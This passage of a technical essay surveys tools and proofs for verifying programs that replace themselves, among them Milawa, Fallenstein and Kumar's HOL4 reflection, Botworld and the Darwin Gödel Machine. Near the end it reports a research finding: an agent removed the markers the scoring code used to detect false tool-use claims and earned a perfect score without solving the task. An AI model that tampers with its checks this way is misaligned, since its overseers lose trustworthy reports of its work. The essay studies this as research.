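Ioannidis and colleagues report the size of three case studies:

| System | What they proved | Lines of definitions | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin scheduler | any given thread runs again and again | 137 | 362 |
| Shared memory with two security levels | no process reads data above its permission level | 174 | 242 |
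| Leader election in a ring | the processes eventually elect a leader | 123 | 115 |

In the election, the processes first compare candidates and then announce the winner. A single rank for both phases would be awkward, so the proof handles them separately, with a simpler rank for each. It assumes that no process or message fails.

They also verified programs from a standard set of test problems. In one, a loop moves units from a counter c to a counter r, and the claim is that either c starts at N or less, or r eventually reaches N. The proof covers every starting value and every N, because the total r + c never changes and c keeps falling. Statements like this one, which cover all numbers, are difficult to verify with a model checker.

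These are small systems. Ticl is also better at breaking a goal into smaller ones than at combining known facts into new ones, and Ioannidis and colleagues leave some rules for combining facts to future work. Ioannidis said in the 2026 CSLib discussion that a port to Lean was under way.

### Properties that compare runs

Some requirements on a successor relate two runs. For example, a parent might require that for every run of the successor, the original has a run with the same visible actions. Properties that relate several runs are called hyperproperties. Correnson and Finkbeiner's framework HyCo, also in Rocq, handles hyperproperties of the form "for every run of one program, there is a run of another such that the two runs stay in a given relation". The relation must be a safety relation, which is the equivalent of a safety goal for a pair of runs.

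HyCo matches the runs of two programs one event at a time. For each event the first program can produce, the user chooses a matching event for the second and shows that the relation still holds. Parameterized coinduction lets the user end the proof when the pair of programs returns to an earlier state.

Correnson and Finkbeiner verify two small examples. The first is a server that repeatedly reads a number and outputs it. They prove that for every run there is another run whose outputs are twice as large. If the first run reads v, the user chooses 2v as the second run's input. Both runs then output their numbers and return to the start of the loop, where the user finishes the proof by applying the remembered claim.

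In the second example, one program outputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the other adds an arbitrary number to its total before each output. The claim is again that the second can always output twice as much as the first. The user adds the invariant that the second total is twice the first, and chooses 2 as the number to add in each round.

To show that the method is sound, Correnson and Finkbeiner have to combine infinitely many separate choices into one complete run. This requires the axiom of functional choice, which states that if every situation has a suitable reply, some function maps each situation to a suitable reply.

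The method can't prove every true statement of this form, because the second run has to reply without knowing what the first will do later. For example, of the two finite-state agents from earlier, Picky can produce every sequence of offers and chocolates that Easygoing can. But after an offer, Picky must commit to dark or milk before Easygoing has revealed which it will take, so the step-by-step match fails.

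### Automatic tools for finite systems

If an agent may choose its successors only from a finite catalogue, we can represent each program as a state. Each state has a yes or no action that leads back to itself and an accept arrow to each program it accepts. A model checker can then decide whether a program is good without a proof from the user.

mCRL2, a toolset for analysing concurrent systems, checks formulas of the modal μ-calculus. In these formulas, `<a>F` means that some a-step leads to a state where F holds, and `[a]F` means that every a-step does. Three of the goals from earlier sections look like this:

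```
nu X. (<yes>true && [accept]X)

mu X. (<yes>true || (<accept>true && [accept]X))

nu S. mu R. (<accept>true &&
  ((<yes>true && [accept]S) || (<no>true && [accept]R)))
```

The first formula is the chocolate goal, the second requires every line to reach a yes eventually, and the third requires this again and again. mCRL2 turns a formula and a system into equations with true-or-false unknowns, and records whether to take the greatest or the least solution for each unknown. For the Copier and the first formula, the equation reduces to X = X, and the answer is true because `nu` selects the greatest solution. The Procrastinator and the second formula give the same equation, but the operator is `mu`, which selects the least solution, so the answer is false.

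Other tools shrink a system by merging bisimilar states. CoPaR does this by partition refinement for many types of system, including weighted and probabilistic automata. *CoPaR* (Deifel, Milius and colleagues, 2018) gives typical running times proportional to m log n or m log n log m for a system with n states and m edges. For several types of system, these match the running times of the best known specialised algorithms.

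Memory limits CoPaR more than time does. A later version spreads the work over several processes and uses a simpler algorithm. On a weighted automaton with 86,852 states and about 4.3 million transitions, it took 71 seconds with 32 processes, compared with 537 seconds for the original. It also handled an automaton with 1.3 million states and 65 million transitions in about 23 minutes, using about 7 gigabytes of memory per process.

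mCRL2 can merge bisimilar states too. *Fast Coalgebraic Bisimilarity Minimization* compares it with a tool called Boa on a standard collection of large systems, in files of up to hundreds of megabytes. *Fast Coalgebraic Bisimilarity Minimization* reports that Boa was significantly faster even though it works for many types of system, and that both tools found the same number of groups in every case. mCRL2 supports more notions of bisimilarity, including one that ignores some internal steps.

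COOL determines whether any system could satisfy a given formula in a coalgebraic logic. This would let a designer test a goal before writing an agent. For example, a goal might require that every program in the line accept at least one successor and that every line end. Each requirement is reasonable alone, but no system satisfies both, and a satisfiability checker can detect this.

These tools are no longer guaranteed to give an answer once an agent may accept any program it can read. A designer can still use them on a finite model of the agent, but must then show separately that the model matches the code.

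### When an AI system writes the proof

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs was a major reason not to verify software. Ticl has 20,000 lines of lemmas for the general groundwork alone. By 2026, AI systems could write long proofs for a proof assistant to check, including proofs of new mathematical results. This suits coinduction well because the hard part is usually guessing the invariant or the rank, and a wrong guess only makes the check fail. The kernel checks every proof the same way, so a parent doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it, and a candidate successor could even supply its own proof.

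The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the stated theorem. Someone still has to decide what the theorem should be, and the definitions in it can be wrong in ways that no check will reveal. Suppose a designer wants every line of successors to reach a yes eventually, and writes in Lean:

```lean
def Eventually (yes : P → Prop) (accepts : P → P → Prop) (x : P) : Prop :=
  yes x ∨ ((∃ y, accepts x y) ∧ ∀ y, accepts x y → Eventually yes accepts y)
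coinductive_fixpoint
```

An AI system could quickly prove that the Procrastinator satisfies this definition by using the set that contains only the Procrastinator, and Lean would accept the proof. The definition should have used the keyword `inductive_fixpoint`.

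## Verified programs that replace themselves

The proof tools described so far check a program before it runs. A program that replaces itself needs a checker that works while the program is running, on code that did not exist when the designers finished their proofs.

### An operating system that installs proved updates

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The simplest safe design has a fixed replacement mechanism. It installs a new version only if it is given a proof that the version is safe until its own replacement, and only if the version's replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged or missing. The designers then need to show only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that any statement with a valid proof is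 true.

The chocolate problem has a program of this kind, which we can call the Caretaker. Let T be Peano arithmetic again. The Caretaker says yes to chocolate and accepts a program Y exactly when Y's code for judging successors is identical to its own and T proves that Y says yes. To prove the Caretaker good, let S contain every program that says yes and has this judging code. If T is sound, every program that a member of S accepts is also in S, so S ⊆ Φ(S). The Caretaker accepts itself, because T only has to prove that it says yes. It also allows a successor to change everything except the judging code.

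A more general mechanism would require only a proof that the new version is safe, including any new replacement mechanism it introduces. Updates could then change the checker too, but each version would have to trust proofs about the next, which leads to the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Kumar used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), to build the reasoning principle that verifying the operating system would require, but they did not build the operating system itself.

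### From provable to true

The principle is about HOL's own proofs, so Fallenstein and Kumar had to describe HOL within HOL4. They call the described logic "inner HOL" and the logic used to describe it "outer HOL". For a given sentence φ, they want to prove in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

Half of this came from earlier work by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues. Their *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* proved in HOL4 that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem, because the claim would hold trivially if inner HOL had no models. HOL cannot prove that a model exists, since that would prove HOL's consistency.

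Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which provides a model. Such a cardinal is an uncountable size that one cannot reach from smaller sets, either by taking all the subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that such a cardinal exists, but set theorists often assume one does.

The other half is to ensure that φ means the same in the model as outside. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that handles one sentence at a time. It copies the values of each outer type into the model, keeping distinct values distinct. It then works through the sentence from its smallest parts upwards, proving for each part that the inner meaning is the copy of the outer meaning. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model and therefore true outside. The program produces this implication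 even when φ is false, because the implication doesn't require that inner HOL proves φ. The program is about 1,800 lines of code, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

φ must not mention the type that supplies the model, because that type can't be copied into itself. MIRI's *New paper* says the project was partly meant to find engineering difficulties that theory alone might miss, and that the most important ones came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets a theorem refer to an unspecified type.

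### Two counters that cancel

This principle works only once. The outer proof assumes an inaccessible cardinal, but the inner proof may use only HOL's ordinary axioms. If the inner proof also assumes an inaccessible cardinal, the outer proof needs two. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore keep two counts:

- Safe t v means that system v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Safe 0 v is about v alone.
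- LCA t means that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. LCA 0 assumes none.

The replacement mechanism installs v only if it receives a proof in inner HOL that

for every t, if LCA t, then Safe t v.

The reflection principle turns such a proof into a fact of outer HOL, at the cost of one more cardinal:

for every t, if LCA (t + 1), then Safe t v.

Let v₀ be the initial system. Suppose its designers have verified everything except its replacement mechanism, so that Safe 0 v₀ holds. We can now prove that v₀ meets its own requirement, "for every t, if LCA t, then Safe t v₀".

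1. For t = 0, the designers have already proved it.
2. For t = n + 1, assume LCA (n + 1), and let v be any version that v₀ installs. Since v₀ has checked the required proof about v, the reflection principle gives Safe n v.
3. So v₀ behaves safely, and every version it installs is safe for n updates. Hence Safe (n + 1) v₀.

Trusting a proof raises the number of cardinals by one, and moving on to the next version lowers the number of remaining updates by one. For three updates, the counts are:

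| System | Updates still to cover | Inaccessible cardinals assumed |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 3 | 3 |
| its first update | 2 | 2 |
| its second update | 1 | 1 |
| its third update | 0 | 0 |

The requirement covers every t, so no version has a number built into its code. Each update can therefore keep the general mechanism and reuse the same argument, so the sequence of versions can continue indefinitely. This is parametric polymorphism with large cardinals in place of the unspecified number κ. Fallenstein and Kumar call it model polymorphism because the proof may use a slightly different model for each t.

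If behaving safely means saying yes to chocolate, Safe t v means that v is in Φᵗ⁺¹(All), so "for every t, Safe t v" means that v survives every finite round of striking out. For the chocolate goal, those survivors are exactly νΦ, so the operating system's requirement is a coinductive safety property written as a series of finite stages. The proof also depends on these stages, because if the requirement were just that v is good, a handover would have no number to lower, but trusting a proof would still require a stronger assumption each time.

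The designers still have to assume LCA t for every t to conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal κ with κ inaccessible cardinals below it, provides a model where this assumption is true. A much weaker condition would be enough, namely one inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many below it. Few people would reject an operating system over doubts about large cardinals, but the assumption can't be eliminated, because v₀ never proves its own safety outright.

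### The Botworld agent

Fallenstein and Kumar left building an actual self-modifying system to future work, and then began building one. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes their progress with Botworld, a simulated grid world where robots can build, inspect, destroy and program other robots. They aimed to build an agent that can turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same overall design. Safety might mean, for example, that a particular robot survives.

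The agent follows the design with an untrusted suggester, a proof checker and a default action. By 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had formalized Botworld, designed the agent and partly proved it correct, but the library for model polymorphism was unfinished.

The agent should be able to run whatever suggester program it has, but verified methods for running newly supplied code were still a research topic, so Kumar and Fallenstein spliced the suggester's code into the agent's. In *Cakes That Bake Cakes*, Sewell, Myreen and colleagues (2023) later gave CakeML, the project's programming language, verified support for compiling and running new code.

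Another difficulty was the size of the proofs. The suggester's proof must include a description of Botworld, the agent's utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism. The reflection program's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein wrote an alternative that turns as many definitions as possible into axioms.

Building a self-improving Botworld agent was estimated to take four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it depends on. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce this time, though the estimate also covers designing the agent and its environment.

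### Milawa, a prover that upgrades its checker

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa really does replace its own proof checker. Its initial checker accepts only proofs that spell out every elementary step. A command called "switch" replaces it with a checker that a user has written, provided that the user has first proved a fidelity claim:

whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, there is a proof of φ that the initial checker would accept.

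The checker in use must verify the proof of this claim. The project's page, *Milawa*, labels the checkers A, B, C and so on. A verifies B and B verifies C, but each one may accept only formulas that A could also accept. Small departures therefore can't add up, though they could if each program were compared only with the one before it.

The fidelity claim resembles Wei Dai's subset rule, with formulas in place of successors. Both avoid the Löbian obstacle because they compare two tests without implying that either is right. The fidelity claim also permits a checker that rejects every proof, just as the subset rule permits the Refuser. But a Milawa checker can accept more than the checker before it, as long as it stays within what the initial checker would allow, whereas the Subsetter's successors can never accept more than the program before them.

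The new checkers prove no new theorems, but their proofs are much shorter. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes eleven levels. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, such as deriving "B or A" from "A or B" in one step. Higher levels add rewriting and case analysis, and a single step at Level 11 can apply a series of proof methods. One example proof took nearly nine hours to check at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11. At Level 1, the attempt to construct the proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

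Reaching Level 11 requires proving 13,563 theorems, and the proofs fill 8.4 gigabytes. The whole process takes five days on Jitawa, a verified system for running Lisp programs.

All of this depends on the initial checker being correct. Myreen and Davis, in the 2014 conference version of *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 2,000-line kernel follows that logic, and that Jitawa runs the kernel correctly. Together these results show that if the system's x86 machine code finishes on a given input, it either reports an error or prints only true theorems, however many times it has switched checkers.

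The proof about the kernel uses an invariant that includes the condition that the current checker accepts only formulas provable in Milawa's logic. Myreen and Davis show that every command, including "switch", preserves this invariant. As in the coinduction rule, they look one step ahead from an arbitrary permitted state, and the conclusion covers every later checker. They found two minor bugs, neither of which seemed to allow a false theorem.

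The fidelity claim is about a function defined in Milawa's logic, but the kernel runs a compiled Lisp program. The proof would be useless if the two could differ. Milawa therefore defines every function in the logic and in Lisp at the same time, and prevents users from redefining the kernel's functions. An agent that approves a successor's source code needs a similar guarantee that the program that runs will match that code.

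The theorem still assumes that its model of the x86 processor is accurate and that a few hundred lines of unverified code, which start Jitawa and handle its input and output, are correct.

### Accepting nothing extra, or accepting only truths

Milawa's condition is syntactic, since it concerns which formulas have proofs. For an extensible version of HOL, Fallenstein and Kumar propose the semantic condition that every sentence the new checker accepts must be true.

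Suppose a new checker works like the old one but also accepts "the old checker's logic is consistent" as an axiom. The old logic can't prove this axiom, so Milawa's condition rules out the new checker. Under the semantic condition, a user could install it by proving that the axiom is true, using a large-cardinal assumption. An agent can therefore strengthen its mathematics under the semantic condition, while Milawa's condition only lets it work faster.

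The disadvantage of requiring a proof of truth is that it needs the reflection principle, and therefore nested cardinals for the process to continue, whereas a fidelity proof needs only facts about which proofs exist. Fallenstein and Kumar left a practical comparison of the two conditions to future work.

For an agent with a fixed goal, I would expect Milawa's condition to be enough in most cases.

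### Programs that overwrite their own instructions

Jitawa compiles new functions into machine code while it runs, so its verification had to cover instructions that did not exist at the start. Most verification methods assume that a program's code stays the same. Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg dropped this assumption in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007) by treating instructions as data that a program can read and change.

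Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* explains the method of Cai and colleagues. Several blocks of code may be possible at the same address, and a proof must show that one of them is in place whenever execution reaches that address. Cai and colleagues formalized the method in Rocq and verified many small programs, some of which generate code as they run. They proved partial correctness, which doesn't guarantee that a program finishes.

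Their model also leaves out the instruction cache, where a processor keeps copies of instructions. After a program overwrites an instruction in memory, the processor may still execute the old copy, so a successor could be fully installed in memory while parts of its predecessor were still running. Myreen's model includes the cache and treats data as code only when it is safe to execute. Myreen used this model to verify a compiler that produces x86 instructions on demand. The generated code can call the compiler, which can then change the code that called it.

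*Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* automates some of this work with an analyser, itself verified in Rocq, that finds memory-safety properties of self-modifying programs. The paper reports running the analyser on several of Cai and colleagues' examples. In *Smocq*, Buzzetti (2026) extends a Rocq tool to programs that modify even part of a single instruction. Buzzetti verifies a toy program in detail and sketches a proof for a hot patcher, which updates software without stopping it.

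These methods can show that a handover happens as intended, but they don't determine which successor to accept. Myreen's compiler can generate an unlimited number of programs, but it always uses the same verified translation. A chocolate program has to evaluate candidates from any source, so it also needs a checker.

### Should the checker itself be replaceable?

A fixed checker is much easier to verify. The designers only have to prove it correct once, and the argument for the Caretaker needs no nested cardinals. An agent with a fixed checker could still improve a great deal, because it could rewrite its proof search any number of times and keep the same checker.

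Speed is the main practical argument for replacing the checker, and the gap between Milawa's nine hours and three minutes shows how much difference it can make. But Fallenstein and Kumar cite a review by John Harrison that found no evidence that reflection of this kind ever makes an infeasible proof method feasible, although it sometimes brings large speed-ups. Milawa's failed Level 1 proof looks like a counterexample, but much of the difficulty may come from Milawa's very simple logic. Davis and Myreen say that proofs in higher-order logic are likely to be much shorter than Milawa's elementary proofs, and that provers such as HOL Light can discard intermediate steps once they have checked them.

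A new checker may also be useful in a new setting. *Self-Certification* describes a type checker for the programming language F* that its developers ran on its own code. Rocq checked the result, after which the F* checker no longer depended on Rocq. It could then do jobs Rocq was not intended for, such as certifying code that arrives from elsewhere while a system is running.

A fixed checker has two deeper problems. Its logic may be too weak to prove that a good successor is safe, and if the checker contains a mistake, the agent can't install a corrected version. The second problem is less serious if people outside the system can replace the checker. Letting the agent replace it would help only if the faulty checker judged its own replacement correctly.

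Even an identical copy of the checker gives no assurance if another part of the successor can overwrite the checker's memory or bypass its verdict. The Caretaker's proof assumes that neither can happen.

Milawa's compromise looks best for a goal like the chocolate goal. The checker in daily use can change, but the standard for judging it and the command that installs it stay the same. A fully replaceable checker is worth its extra assumptions only if the agent needs a stronger logic than the one it started with.

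### Proofs or tests

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search. While it works on its task, it also searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. The proof must follow from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and utility function. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite. Schmidhuber argued that the rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms, because the comparison already includes the option of waiting for a better one.

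The Gödel machine runs into the Löbian obstacle if its proof that a rewrite is beneficial depends on the new version's later proofs being right. A more immediate problem in practice is that people can rarely prove that a change to a complex AI system will be beneficial overall.

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that edits its own code but not the language model it runs on. The system repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, has it produce a modified version of itself, and tests that version on programming tasks. Versions that still work join the archive, even if they score worse than their parents, because a weak version may lead to a better one. The best score on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

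The agents could not change the tests or the rule for picking parents, so this system also has a fixed checker, but it gives much weaker assurance. A program that says yes to chocolate a hundred times and then refuses would pass a test with a hundred questions. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have run tools. One agent removed the markers that the scoring code used to detect false claims and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

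A proof about all possible inputs would catch the program that refuses on the hundred-and-first question. But a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for "writes better software", though tests can still measure progress toward it. An agent could therefore accept a successor only if it is proven to meet the agent's safety requirements and passes performance tests.

lispmeister (2026), in *Loom in Lean*, proposes a self-improving agent that keeps or reverts each change according to a verdict from Lean's type checker. An earlier design in the same series used the programming language Elixir, whose runtime system can recover from a crash but can't detect a change that is logically wrong and doesn't crash. The proposal begins with the agent's memory, and the judge stays separate from the code it judges.
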